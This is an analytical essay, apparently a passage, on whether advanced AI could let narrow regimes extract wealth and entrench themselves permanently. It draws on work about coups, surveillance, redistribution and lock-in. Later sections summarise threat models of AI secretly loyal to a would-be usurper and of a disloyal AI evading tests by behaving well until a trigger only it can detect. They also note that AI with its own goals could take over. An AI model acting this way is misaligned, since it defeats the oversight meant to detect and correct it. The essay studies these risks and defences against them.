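A very rich society could look after everyone with a small share of its output. If output per head grew tenfold, giving every person today's average income would take a tenth of output, or a hundredth if it grew a hundredfold. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) makes this point more formally with a model in which AI lowers the pay of workers it can replace but raises output enough that a tax on the workers who gain could leave everybody better off. In the model, the tax has to rise as AI spreads because the gap between the two groups keeps widening.

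In the franchise model, and in the theory that *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) builds on it, an elite that faced no threat of revolt would share nothing, however little sharing cost. Real people are not quite so selfish, and if looking after everyone took only 1 per cent of output, a little goodwill would be enough for those in power to do it.

Oman's history suggests that fear of revolt has often done more than goodwill or wealth to make rulers provide for their people. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received a little over $8,000 per head a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich autocrats build welfare states when they face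 a serious threat of revolt, and Oman's sultan took power in 1970 during a left-wing rebellion. Drago and Laine doubt that rulers would stay this generous if AI helped them detect and suppress every threat.

Goodwill also has to survive each change of ruler. Suppose a new ruler takes over every twenty years and one in ten would end the payments. The chance that somebody ends them within two centuries is

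1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 per cent.

A ruler may want to cut people off from state payments even if it saves him almost nothing, as Kuwait's withdrawals of citizenship suggest. Someone who lives entirely on a state payment has good reason not to annoy the government. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution would give states this economic leverage over their people.

Rulers might also feel that they can't afford to be generous, however rich they are. Drago and Laine argue that a country that taxes its AI companies to pay everybody an income could fall behind one that lets them reinvest the money. Falling behind is a real danger if rival states are close to war, but paying out 1 per cent of output would slow a country's growth only slightly.

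Retired people are the best evidence that a group can do well without working. They receive large pensions in rich democracies, although few of them could hurt the economy by going on strike. They vote in large numbers, and younger voters expect to need pensions too. If whole populations stopped working but kept the vote, they might protect their incomes in the same way. But pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and every democracy so far has needed most of its citizens' work. If AI replaced those workers, governments would lose one important reason to respect people's rights, and it's hard to know how well the remaining reasons would protect those rights.

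### Taxes on AI and broad ownership

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax. AI companies usually charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. With a 10 per cent tax, someone who bought a dollar's worth of tokens would pay another ten cents to the government. Businesses that use AI to make other products would be exempt, to avoid discouraging investment. The cloud companies whose computers run the models would check and report the number of tokens. Because each country would tax the AI that its own residents use, even a country with no AI industry would get some revenue. The tax would be hard to apply to people who run models on their own machines. Irwin and colleagues also accept that the countries that dominate AI might block it.

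Korinek and Lockwood also favour taxing AI services when consumers buy them. They would mostly leave taxes on computing hardware and robots until later, since these discourage productive investment. Any of these taxes could pay for schools and incomes, but only if people already have the political power to persuade a government to impose them and spend the money on the public. Irwin and colleagues urge governments to act before they lose the incentive.

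Other proposals would spread the ownership of AI. A government could buy shares through a public fund, or collect some of a company's tax in shares, an idea that *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* attributes to Bearer-Friend and Polcz. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, much like land. Growiec and colleagues conclude that the most promising ways to reduce inequality permanently are to give everyone capital of their own or to pay everyone an income from taxes on capital. Ownership is now very unequal. Growiec and colleagues report a Gini index, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person has everything), of 0.42 for American incomes and more than 0.9 for holdings of public company shares.

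A public fund would share the wealth, but it would also give the government a large income that doesn't come from its people, which is how the governments of oil states became independent of their people. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016, when the state was short of money, the governor cut the payment to about half of what the usual formula would have given. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature has to approve the dividend like any other spending. Alaskans still receive a dividend because politicians who want to abolish it have to face them at elections, but politicians now bargain over the amount every year.

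A windfall clause, an AI company's promise to share exceptional profits, is even easier to change. OpenAI originally limited how much its investors could earn, but Drago and Laine note that it later moved to remove those limits.

A ruler would find it harder to take away shares that people own themselves than to take away a payment, because he would have to seize property from millions of people. But people may sell their shares. Russia gave nearly all its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many who needed cash sold theirs cheaply. Within a few years, a small group of businessmen controlled many of the most valuable companies. Shareholders also need courts to protect their property. And unlike workers, small shareholders have nothing to withhold, because the company's machines keep running whatever they do.

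Drago and Laine therefore put more weight on keeping people useful. They want developers to build AI that helps people work rather than replacing them, and AI agents that depend on one person's judgement and earn that person a taxable income. They would also forbid AI systems to own assets or sit on company boards. Of these proposals, only useful work would preserve the dependence on people that gave them bargaining power in the past, and Drago and Laine accept that such work can't last for ever. Korinek and Lockwood similarly cite a finding that steering technology towards helping workers stops being effective once labour has lost most of its value. For the longer term, Drago and Laine turn to democratic institutions, a public fund that must pay citizens a fixed share and a constitutional duty to meet basic needs, though they say institutional solutions alone "won't be stable".

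Most of these measures would be easier to pass while people still earn most of a country's income and can still strike. Long advises governments not to change the tax base on the assumption that labour income will decline. That is reasonable advice about rebuilding a whole tax system, but it is a weaker argument against buying shares in AI companies now. Korinek and Lockwood point out that such shares work like insurance, paying modest returns if AI disappoints and large ones if it replaces most workers.

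## What happens if AI replaces soldiers, police and officials

A ruler who lived entirely on income from AI would still need people to guard him, arrest his opponents and run his ministries. Stalin ordered the arrest of millions, but other people had to draw up the lists, make the arrests and guard the camps. Oil money hasn't removed this need, even in the Gulf monarchies. If enough of these people stop obeying, a ruler can lose power within days, however rich he is.

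### When soldiers stop obeying

Ferdinand Marcos lost power in the Philippines this way in February 1986. He had ruled for twenty years and claimed to have won another election. About thirty of the technicians counting the votes by computer walked out, saying the published totals didn't match their own. On 22 February the defence minister and the deputy chief of the armed forces broke with Marcos and shut themselves up in two military camps in Manila with a few hundred soldiers.

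Troops loyal to Marcos could easily have overwhelmed the rebels. But the archbishop of Manila appealed for help on the radio, and hundreds of thousands of people filled the avenue between the camps. Tank crews stopped rather than drive through the crowd. A marine colonel whose guns overlooked one of the camps received repeated orders to fire, and answered that he was still positioning the guns and looking for maps. A helicopter unit landed inside the camp and joined the rebels. Marcos, whom the United States was also urging to leave, flew into exile on 25 February. The colonel and the tank crews had helped bring him down just by delaying.

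Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan looked for this pattern in 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), they found that 53 per cent of mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns were much more likely to succeed when soldiers or police defected, and larger campaigns produced more defections, perhaps because more soldiers had friends and relatives in the crowd. But some soldiers defect because the regime is already losing, so defections are partly a result of a campaign's success.

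Later work shows how rulers can reduce the risk. Sharon Nepstad's *Mutiny and Nonviolence in the Arab Spring* (2013) compares Egypt, where the army refused to fire on protesters in 2011, with Bahrain, where the security forces obeyed. Bahrain's Sunni rulers had filled those forces with Sunnis, many of them foreigners, who had few ties to the mostly Shia protesters. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010. She blamed smaller crowds, too much reliance on street protest, and governments that had learned from earlier uprisings.

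Iran's rulers survived a huge uprising in January 2026 because enough armed men obeyed. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) reports that millions of people protested in all 31 provinces, although the government had installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke the dress code. Cameras could identify protesters, but the regime still needed people willing to shoot them. It used live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and may have killed more than thirty thousand people.

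### Watching subordinates

AI could protect a ruler from subordinates who refuse orders, either by watching them more closely or by doing their jobs. Gunitsky (2026) draws this distinction in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, where he summarises an article he and the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote for *Foreign Affairs*.

Closer surveillance is most dangerous to people who plot in groups. If each of ten conspirators has a 5 per cent chance of giving the plot away, the chance that it stays secret is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. If AI raises each person's risk to 20 per cent, that falls to about 11 per cent. Civil servants who resist more quietly, by leaking or working slowly, would also be easier to find. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that officials have been able to resist abuses because politicians can't see everything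 they think and do. AI tools can now merge records once kept in separate systems, which helps leaders identify and punish officials they consider disloyal.

China has tried using AI to monitor its officials, though mainly to find corruption. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's discipline bodies developed a system, which its researchers called Zero Trust, that could compare more than 150 government databases. It searched for signs such as a jump in an official's savings or a relative's bid for a public contract, and alerted the authorities if the estimated chance of corruption passed a set level. Investigators could also use satellite images to check whether a village had built the road it had received money for.

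Chen (2019), in *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*, reported that the system had caught 8,721 officials since 2012. Most of them kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. The trial covered only 30 counties and cities, about 1 per cent of the country's administrative area, and most were poor and remote because the researchers wanted to avoid large-scale resistance from officials. Several local governments switched the system off anyway. Some officials questioned whether a computer had any legal right to read their records, and a disciplinary official in one county said nobody there had been willing to supply the data without pressure.

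Gunitsky thinks Zero Trust probably worked too well for local governments to tolerate. The main evidence comes from people who worked on the system and had some reason to blame its opponents. The system was also weak at explaining its conclusions, which investigators had to check. But the officials it monitored controlled the data it needed, so they could obstruct it.

Officials don't seem to have stopped this kind of monitoring for long. *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (Kam, 2025) describes a new campaign that uses tools such as the Chinese AI model DeepSeek. According to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*, investigators in Zhejiang province detained a manager of state assets in January 2025 after AI flagged several tenders. *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang, 2026) reported that the party's top discipline commission was still expanding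 its digital supervision a year later. Local officials could shut down a small trial, but Xi Jinping has personally backed the newer campaign.

A ruler who watches his subordinates closely still needs them to act. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that the people who enforce an autocrat's orders can shirk, defect or disobey. Surveillance might have exposed the defence minister in Manila, who had been plotting for months, but it would have been less useful against a tank driver who decided to disobey only when he saw people kneeling in the road.

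### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Police can also use AI to watch the public, which may reduce the number of officers they need. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied whether facial recognition helps Chinese police prevent unrest. It combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with about 28,000 contracts between security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

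Police bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below a province) rose by one standard deviation, AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The places with the most AI therefore tend to have had the most unrest, which makes it hard to tell whether the AI works.

Beraja and colleagues dealt with this problem by using the weather, which no local government can choose. When people were protesting elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and rain helped to predict whether a prefecture would have unrest too. If *A* is the amount of AI that local police had already bought, in standard deviations above the average, the effect of such weather on unrest was about

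0.92 − 0.23*A*.

At the average level of AI, a one-standard-deviation shift towards weather that favoured unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. With one standard deviation more AI, the weather's effect was a quarter smaller, at 0.69. Police who bought both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced the weather's effect by more than half, while cameras alone made no difference.

AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no similar effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run local governments that like new technology. But the main estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. Police departments also didn't buy AI at random, and policing might have changed in some other way at the same time.

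In the year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is some evidence that AI can reduce a regime's need for police, although AI also created work for officers who could use it. Companies that won a first contract to supply the police after local unrest had produced about 49 per cent more software two years later, including products for ordinary customers. Repression therefore seems to have encouraged innovation in this industry, whereas rulers in many of the historical cases blocked technology that might weaken them.

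Most of the unrest that Beraja and colleagues counted was local and far from threatening the party, and they don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Preventing protests would also remove only part of an autocrat's risk. Svolik found that insiders overthrow far more autocrats than popular uprisings do.

### Replacing subordinates

A ruler who replaced insiders with AI would no longer have insiders to fear. Gunitsky quotes Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian state broadcaster RT, saying that some of its presenters don't exist and therefore "won't get arrested". Such presenters also can't protest on air as Marina Ovsyannikova did in 2022, when she interrupted a Russian news broadcast with an anti-war sign. A ruler with capable AI officials that couldn't change sides would not have to choose between competence and loyalty.

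The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious official plan. According to Gunitsky, its prime minister announced in 2026 that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) would take over half of federal government operations within two years. In 2025, Russia's digital development minister said that AI could replace half of the country's officials or slightly more.

These are stated goals, and half of a government's operations might be mainly routine work such as renewing licences. Automating that work would give the Emirati rulers little political independence if people still commanded the army and the police. But government jobs are also one of the main ways Gulf rulers share oil income with citizens. If rulers automated the work and kept paying the salaries, citizens would still have the income but could no longer disrupt the government by refusing to work.

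### Who would have to cooperate in a coup

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider replacement that goes much further. They argue that AI better than the best human experts could allow a very small group, or even one person, to seize a state, including an established democracy. Their argument depends on whose cooperation the plotters would need.

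| People | A coup today | A coup with advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | Some units must take part and the others must not intervene | AI-controlled forces could do both |
| Officials | Enough must keep working for the new rulers | AI could run much of the government |
| Workers | They can resist by going on strike | AI could do their work |
| People who build, buy and check AI | They have no special role | They must fail to prevent the AI from serving the plotters |

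They describe three ways this could become possible. The head of a government or company could openly insist on AI that puts his orders first. In one of their examples, officials hurriedly buy military robots during an international crisis and never settle what the robots should do if the head of state gives an illegal order. Someone might also secretly make AI systems loyal to himself. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to outmatch everyone else.

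Past usurpers still needed their allies after taking power, which gave those allies some bargaining power. Davidson and his colleagues point out that a ruler with enough loyal AI could replace even the people who had helped him.

Replacing soldiers with AI would also change the chance that every unit obeys an order. Suppose twenty units are ordered to fire on a crowd, and each commander independently has a one in ten chance of refusing. The chance that all twenty obey is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. If the units instead run copies of one AI system with the same one in ten chance of refusing, the copies will probably all make the same choice, so the chance that all twenty obey is about 90 per cent.

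Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, worries about this loss of independent judgement. In today's armies, officers and soldiers can refuse an illegal order, so one bad order, hack or traitor can't subvert the whole force. He suggests borrowing safeguards from the control of nuclear weapons. Some check that an order is genuine or limit how many weapons one person can access. Others require several people to agree, or allow subordinates to refuse a clearly illegal order. A ruler will usually welcome protection against hackers and impostors, but he has a reason to resist checks on his own orders.

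Davidson and his colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from controlling enough of it to stage a coup. They also want independent experts to examine AI systems for hidden loyalties, and developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups. These measures would keep more people able to refuse to cooperate with a coup. Legislators, officers and engineers can insist on them more easily while the army still consists mostly of people.

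Past coups can't show how likely any of this is, because every one of them needed human supporters. The argument also assumes AI well beyond what existed in 2025 and governments willing to give it control of weapons. But if those conditions held, the kind of refusals that brought down Marcos would no longer be possible, and it is hard to see what inside the country would take their place.

### Dependence on engineers

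Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that rulers can escape dependence on other people so easily. AI systems need engineers to build, maintain and retrain them, and the ruler can't judge whether they do this work honestly. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers digital praetorians, after the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperors' bodyguards, who auctioned the throne in AD 193. Engineers could influence which threats the ruler hears about, and in a crisis they could side with a rival by letting warnings reach the ruler late.

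Russia's government already treats technical staff as people it needs to keep. When many of them left the country after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, it exempted technology firms from taxes, subsidised their workers' mortgages and let those workers defer military service. Gunitsky thinks the government has to look after far more people than an AI system would require, because it can't know in advance which engineers it will need.

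This supports the idea that people who are hard to replace get better treatment, but the benefits went to a small, well-paid group. Engineers who can threaten a ruler may get cheap mortgages, or a new ruler they prefer, and neither would give most people more power. Rulers can try to make the industry depend on them in return. Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, notes that Xi has placed a close ally in charge of science and technology policy, while the state promotes AI companies that follow his priorities and disciplines more independent entrepreneurs. Kaire suggests the new elites this creates could become an alternative base of support for Xi.

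AI that maintained itself would remove most of the engineers' power. Gunitsky expects rulers to keep needing engineers for the foreseeable future, though he mentions an AI researcher who was convinced these systems would soon be fully autonomous. If they were, the ruler would have to trust the AI itself. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who seized power with AI would make it very easy for AI systems with goals of their own to take over, because he couldn't easily use people to keep those systems in check. That danger might deter a careful ruler, but it wouldn't give his subjects any way to bargain with him.

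### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Most autocracies can't build the most advanced AI and have to rent it from abroad. According to Gunitsky, two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate the Emirates' largest AI project, a data centre in Abu Dhabi. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using the two most advanced models from Anthropic, another American company. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody until the government lifted the restriction at the end of the month. A ruler whose police relied on such a model could lose access to it overnight.

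Gunitsky compares this with the old practice of hiring foreign guards, who have no local allies to plot with. In 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid an American security contractor's company about half a billion dollars for a battalion of foreigners who could put down revolts. Foreign soldiers can be more reliable than local ones, but their own government or paymaster can call them home.

Some rulers could avoid this dependence. DeepSeek and several other developers publish models that anyone can download, and no foreign government can switch off a copy that runs on a ruler's own computers. Self-maintaining AI would also reduce the need for foreign technicians. But the computers would still need replacement chips, and very few companies can make the most advanced ones. Rulers could therefore depend on chipmakers even after they no longer need engineers, at least until their country's AI could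 build and run its own chip factories.

Foreign suppliers have no particular reason to use their power on behalf of the ruler's subjects. A government that controls a ruler's AI could demand political reforms, or ask for military bases and cheap oil. It might also help him stay in power, as Russia and Iran helped Assad.

### What AI can learn from frightened people

Autocrats struggle to find out what their subjects think, and AI trained on what frightened people write may have the same problem. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the digital dictator's dilemma. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes his summary of an experiment with data on censorship in China. AI was less accurate at censoring where there had already been more censorship and repression, and its accuracy fell further in a crisis, when people suddenly revealed what they thought.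 More data of the same kind did not easily solve the problem.

Anastasopoulos and Lian add that serious opponents are rare. Suppose police scan a million people, ten of whom are real threats, with a system that classifies 99 per cent of people correctly. It will probably find all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand people flagged is a threat. A higher alarm threshold would spare many of the innocent people but miss some of the threats.

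Officials can also misuse such systems. During the Covid pandemic, China gave people a colour code on their phones that determined where they could go. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank customers red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. Anastasopoulos and Lian think such grievances fed the nationwide protests that November. The government then dropped most of its restrictions and quietly detained some of the protesters.

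They conclude that better AI can't solve the problem, but their arithmetic doesn't support a claim that strong. Cheap AI investigators could perhaps investigate 10,000 people properly, which police officers can't do. If a second check were also 99 per cent accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first's, only about 100 innocent people would remain under suspicion. Some regimes also care little about harming innocent people. Stalin's police arrested enormous numbers of them, and he still held power until he died.

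AI that maintained itself and replaced local officials would also remove the people who now falsify reports to please their superiors. It would be less able to discover the opinions that people hide out of fear. Many of those who hid their opinions before 1989 may not have known what they would do once a crowd had formed. If so, no system could have learned it from their messages. But a ruler with obedient machines would not need to predict an uprising, because he could still put it down after it began.

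### AI in citizens' hands

Citizens can use AI too. Feldstein and Joshi (2026) argue in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* that autocrats now find it much harder to hide corruption. In Hungary, exposure of official corruption and new channels outside the state-controlled media helped voters remove a powerful incumbent. Young protesters in Nepal and Bangladesh used smartphones and social media to organise against nepotism, and forced their leaders from office. Human-rights activists are also learning to use AI agents, according to *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* in the Journal of Democracy.

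Most of these examples involve phones and social media more than advanced AI, and governments have been using the same technology. Feldstein and Joshi report that the average country's score on an index of digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and they attribute much of the rise to AI. In a conversation published as Truex's *Will AI create permanent dictatorships*, the political scientist Molly Roberts recalls that many people expected social media to favour democracy. People used it both to organise and to repress, and she expects the same of AI.

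Bangladesh shows that citizens' tools are not enough on their own to bring down a government. In the summer of 2024 students organised huge protests against Sheikh Hasina's government, and the police killed hundreds of people but failed to stop the protests. On the night of 4 August the army's commanders reportedly decided that their troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. Hasina fled to India the next day. Social media helped bring out the crowds, but the generals could have ordered a massacre, as Iran's rulers did in January 2026.

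Self-maintaining AI wouldn't take these tools away from citizens, although a government that controlled the data centres might. Activists could still document crimes and warn people of arrests. But evidence of corruption also depends on other people acting on it, such as a judge who accepts a case, an election official who counts honestly or an officer who decides not to shoot. The Hungarian government left office because officials carried out the result of an election. If AI that obeyed only the ruler held those posts, citizens could know exactly what he had done and still have nobody inside the state to appeal to.

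## Whether an AI-backed narrow regime could last indefinitely

A ruler with obedient machines in every important post would be safer than any autocrat so far, but his rule might still be far from permanent. A durable regime has a low yearly chance of ending and may last for a century or two, whereas a regime is locked in if it, or the goals it enforces, has become extremely hard to change for thousands of years or longer.

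### How low the hazard would have to be

| Yearly hazard | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% | Almost none |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Since 1946, the average autocracy has had about a 5 per cent chance of ending each year. Cutting that risk to 0.5 per cent would be a bigger improvement than the advantage monarchies have had over military regimes, but a regime with that risk would still almost certainly end within a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need an annual risk of about 1 in 1.4 million.

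These calculations assume that the yearly risk of collapse stays the same. Suppose instead that a regime faces a 5 per cent risk in each year of its first decade, and that the yearly risk halves every ten years as the regime removes one danger after another. It has a 60 per cent chance of surviving the first decade and about a 36 per cent chance of never ending, because the risk shrinks fast enough to keep the total limited. So a regime could start out fairly fragile and gradually become locked in.

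### Caplan on lasting totalitarianism

The economist Bryan Caplan took this possibility seriously well before current AI. His chapter *The totalitarian threat*, published in 2008, is about governments such as Stalin's and Mao's, which used terror to turn people into willing servants of the state. None of the main totalitarian regimes stayed fully totalitarian for long. In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether this was inherent in such regimes or just luck.

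Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war, but Caplan thinks the Soviet Union and China changed mainly because of succession. He argues in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6* that revolutions tend to bring fanatics to power and that the dictators who follow them are usually milder. Deng Xiaoping, for example, was a pragmatist whose son had been crippled by Mao's Red Guards.

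Leaders' belief in their own system also weakened as they compared it with freer countries, since party members could see that people in the West were richer. According to ChinaFile's *The Anatomy of Collapse*, Gorbachev, who was born after the revolution, came to power to find that the Soviet Union had lost a sixty-year competition with the West.

A totalitarian state could try to shield its future leaders from such comparisons. But while it has freer rivals, it must let capable people learn what those rivals are doing or fall dangerously behind. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because it would have no rivals to keep up with and its officials would have no freer country to envy. According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a page by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Caplan thought that better surveillance, techniques for controlling behaviour and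 longer lives for leaders could also help such a government last. He worried that people might accept it as protection against another catastrophe, such as climate change.

Caplan's history doesn't apply equally well to every narrow regime. China became much less totalitarian under Deng, but the Communist Party stayed in power. Caplan thinks that only a small part of totalitarian brutality was necessary to keep power, and that the rest was meant to change how people behaved. A ruler who only wants an income can do without most of that brutality, and he has no ideology to lose faith in. Knowing about richer countries doesn't always soften a ruler either. Kim Jong Un reportedly went to school in Switzerland, but North Korea stayed closed after he took over.

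### The argument that AI makes lock-in possible

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They argue that AGI would make it technically possible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years. They say much less about how likely anyone is to build one. Applied to a narrow regime, the argument needs five premises:

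1. AI can store the regime's goals exactly and apply them to situations its founders never imagined.
2. The AI systems that carry out these goals will go on pursuing them.
3. Those systems have secure hardware and can replace it without anyone else's help.
4. No outside force is strong enough to stop them.
5. Somebody who could build such a system wants to.

Storing the regime's goals looks like the easiest part. A written constitution leaves later generations to argue about what its authors meant. With AGI, a regime could preserve an artificial mind that had discussed the founders' wishes with them at length, and later leaders could consult it about new cases. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a 2025 summary by the philosopher William MacAskill, compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

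Extra copies protect the stored goals from damage. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted before the next check. A system that keeps three copies and follows the majority goes wrong only if at least two of them fail, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.01² − 2 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.03 per cent.

With five copies, the chance that all of them fail is about 0.001 per cent. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so the regime would need to keep them far apart.

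It is much less certain that the AI would stay faithful. Finnveden and his co-authors accept that nobody has yet solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals its designers intend, but they think a dominant regime would face an easier version. Such a regime could ban competing AI, which would let it rely on slow, human-level systems that it had tested very thoroughly.

A faithful system might still change as it learned more about the world. To guard against this, the regime could reset its systems often, have fresh copies supervise more experienced ones, and put hard decisions to a vote among copies that had received the evidence in different orders. A disloyal system might get past these checks by behaving perfectly until it saw a signal its testers couldn't produce. The signal could be the two prime factors of an enormous number, which a computer can easily check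 but can't practically find. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests supervising a system closely whenever it receives such an input, and examining its internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

A very cautious regime could also halt philosophical and technological progress, so that its AI rarely faced a question its founders hadn't considered. Tokugawa Japan almost completely suppressed guns, which was safe only until a stronger outsider arrived.

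A regime would need much more than a guarded data centre to secure its AI's hardware. To stop depending on engineers and foreign suppliers, it would need the AI to run the mines, power stations and factories required to make replacement chips. AGI could do this, since by definition it can do any job a person can.

Finnveden and his co-authors assume that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, perhaps because most of the world's major powers agreed to create it. No state has ever had that much power, but a regime that did could probably afford to watch everyone. In 2022, renting computing power similar to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour. At that price, having an AI guard watch each of eight billion people day and night would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. If the price of computing fell tenfold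 every decade, the same guards would cost about $7 trillion a year after twenty years.

Finnveden and his co-authors concede that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goals they couldn't change later, but a ruler wouldn't have to decide everything at once. AGI could make wars and new technologies arrive so quickly that rulers would need to devote a lot of resources to stability just to stay in power for a normal lifetime. Making the regime last much longer might then take few extra resources.

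These methods could protect free elections as firmly as they protect a dictator, so the outcome would depend heavily on who held power when they became available. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill includes AGI-enforced institutions among the events he considers fairly likely within our lifetimes.

### Dangers that extraction could create

A narrow regime that replaced people with AI throughout the economy and the state would undermine itself only if a broad regime with the same technology would be more secure.

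Extraction seems most likely to endanger an AI-backed regime by splitting the people who control the AI. The more income the rules give to whoever holds power, the more a rival gains by seizing it. In the past, a dictator's allies could enforce a bargain with him only by threatening a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that advanced AI could let people bind themselves indefinitely to commitments, even if both sides later regret them. Two factions that distrust each other might share power by instructing the army's AI to obey only orders that both have approved, though they would first need to trust the engineers who install those instructions.

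If one faction did overthrow another, it would have little reason to include anyone else. The fight could give outsiders an opening, as the divisions among Saint-Domingue's white population did in 1791, but only if the factions destroyed many of the machines or some of the machines stopped obeying.

Extraction might also leave a regime weaker than its rivals, though AI would reduce this effect. Serfdom made Russia poorer because it wasted the effort of people whose work mattered. Once people's work adds almost nothing to output, excluding them barely weakens a regime against other states. A ruling group could still fall behind if it protected its friends' AI companies from better competitors, or spent money on palaces while its rivals built data centres.

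Revolt would also become less dangerous to the regime. Kulveit and colleagues argue that past systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, because they relied on people, and that AI could remove this limit on neglect. North Korea's regime survived the famine of the 1990s, which suggests that the limit was already fairly loose.

Extraction might also end a regime by making its rulers so ashamed of what they were doing to people that they gave up power. If they could still revise the regime's goals, even a 0.1 per cent chance each year of such a change of heart would leave the regime only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. They could prevent this by ordering the AI to ignore any later change of mind, but a ruler who enjoys complete power has little reason to hand it over to a machine.

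### Dangers that any AI-run state would face

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states depend on threats and loyalty, but they can't frighten an AI system into confessing, and it can only simulate devotion to the party. They would also have more angry, unemployed citizens. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues nearly the opposite, that a regime could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI than from people. Which argument holds depends mostly on whether alignment works. If it does, a ruler won't need to threaten his AI, and his automated police could probably deal with the angry citizens. If it fails, he could lose control of the army and the police at the same time.

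A democracy that gave unreliable AI control of its army would be in similar danger, so the risk comes mainly from the technology. But narrow rule could make it worse, because a ruler who feared sabotage might forbid outsiders to examine his systems, leaving nobody independent to look for faults.

The AI that replaced such a ruler might not treat people any better. Thompson (2026) is more optimistic in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, which applies Olson's reasoning about bandits to a very powerful AI that cares nothing for people. If people can flee to a rival AI, each AI has a reason to take less from them. If they can't flee, a patient AI still leaves them enough to keep them productive. People might even be able to bargain with an AI that had no long-term interest in them by threatening to produce only what they needed to survive. That would leave little to steal, so the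 AI might do better to pay them in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that people can't punish or escape.

All of this assumes that people produce something the AI wants. If machines can produce it more cheaply, and people occupy land or use energy that the AI could use, even a very patient AI has no economic reason to keep them alive.

Copied systems can also fail together, and a majority vote doesn't protect against that. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance that every copy has the same design flaw, adding more copies can't reduce the risk below 0.1 per cent. A ruler could use systems from several designers, but a rival might gain control of one of them. Finnveden and his co-authors say they are most uncertain about cybersecurity when estimating how much control a dominant regime would need, because a single hack might do worldwide damage if power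 were centralised enough. Narrow rule is partly responsible for this risk, since a ruler who trusts nobody has a strong reason to centralise.

Natural disasters are a much smaller threat. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural events have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation this century. A regime that faced only this risk would have about a 99 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand years and a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million. An AI-run regime might face even less risk, because machines don't catch diseases, and with nuclear power they could keep running if an asteroid impact blocked out the sun for years. Droughts like those that Kemp thinks destroyed societies weakened by extraction might not harm an AI-run regime at all.

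### Why past forecasts of permanent rule failed

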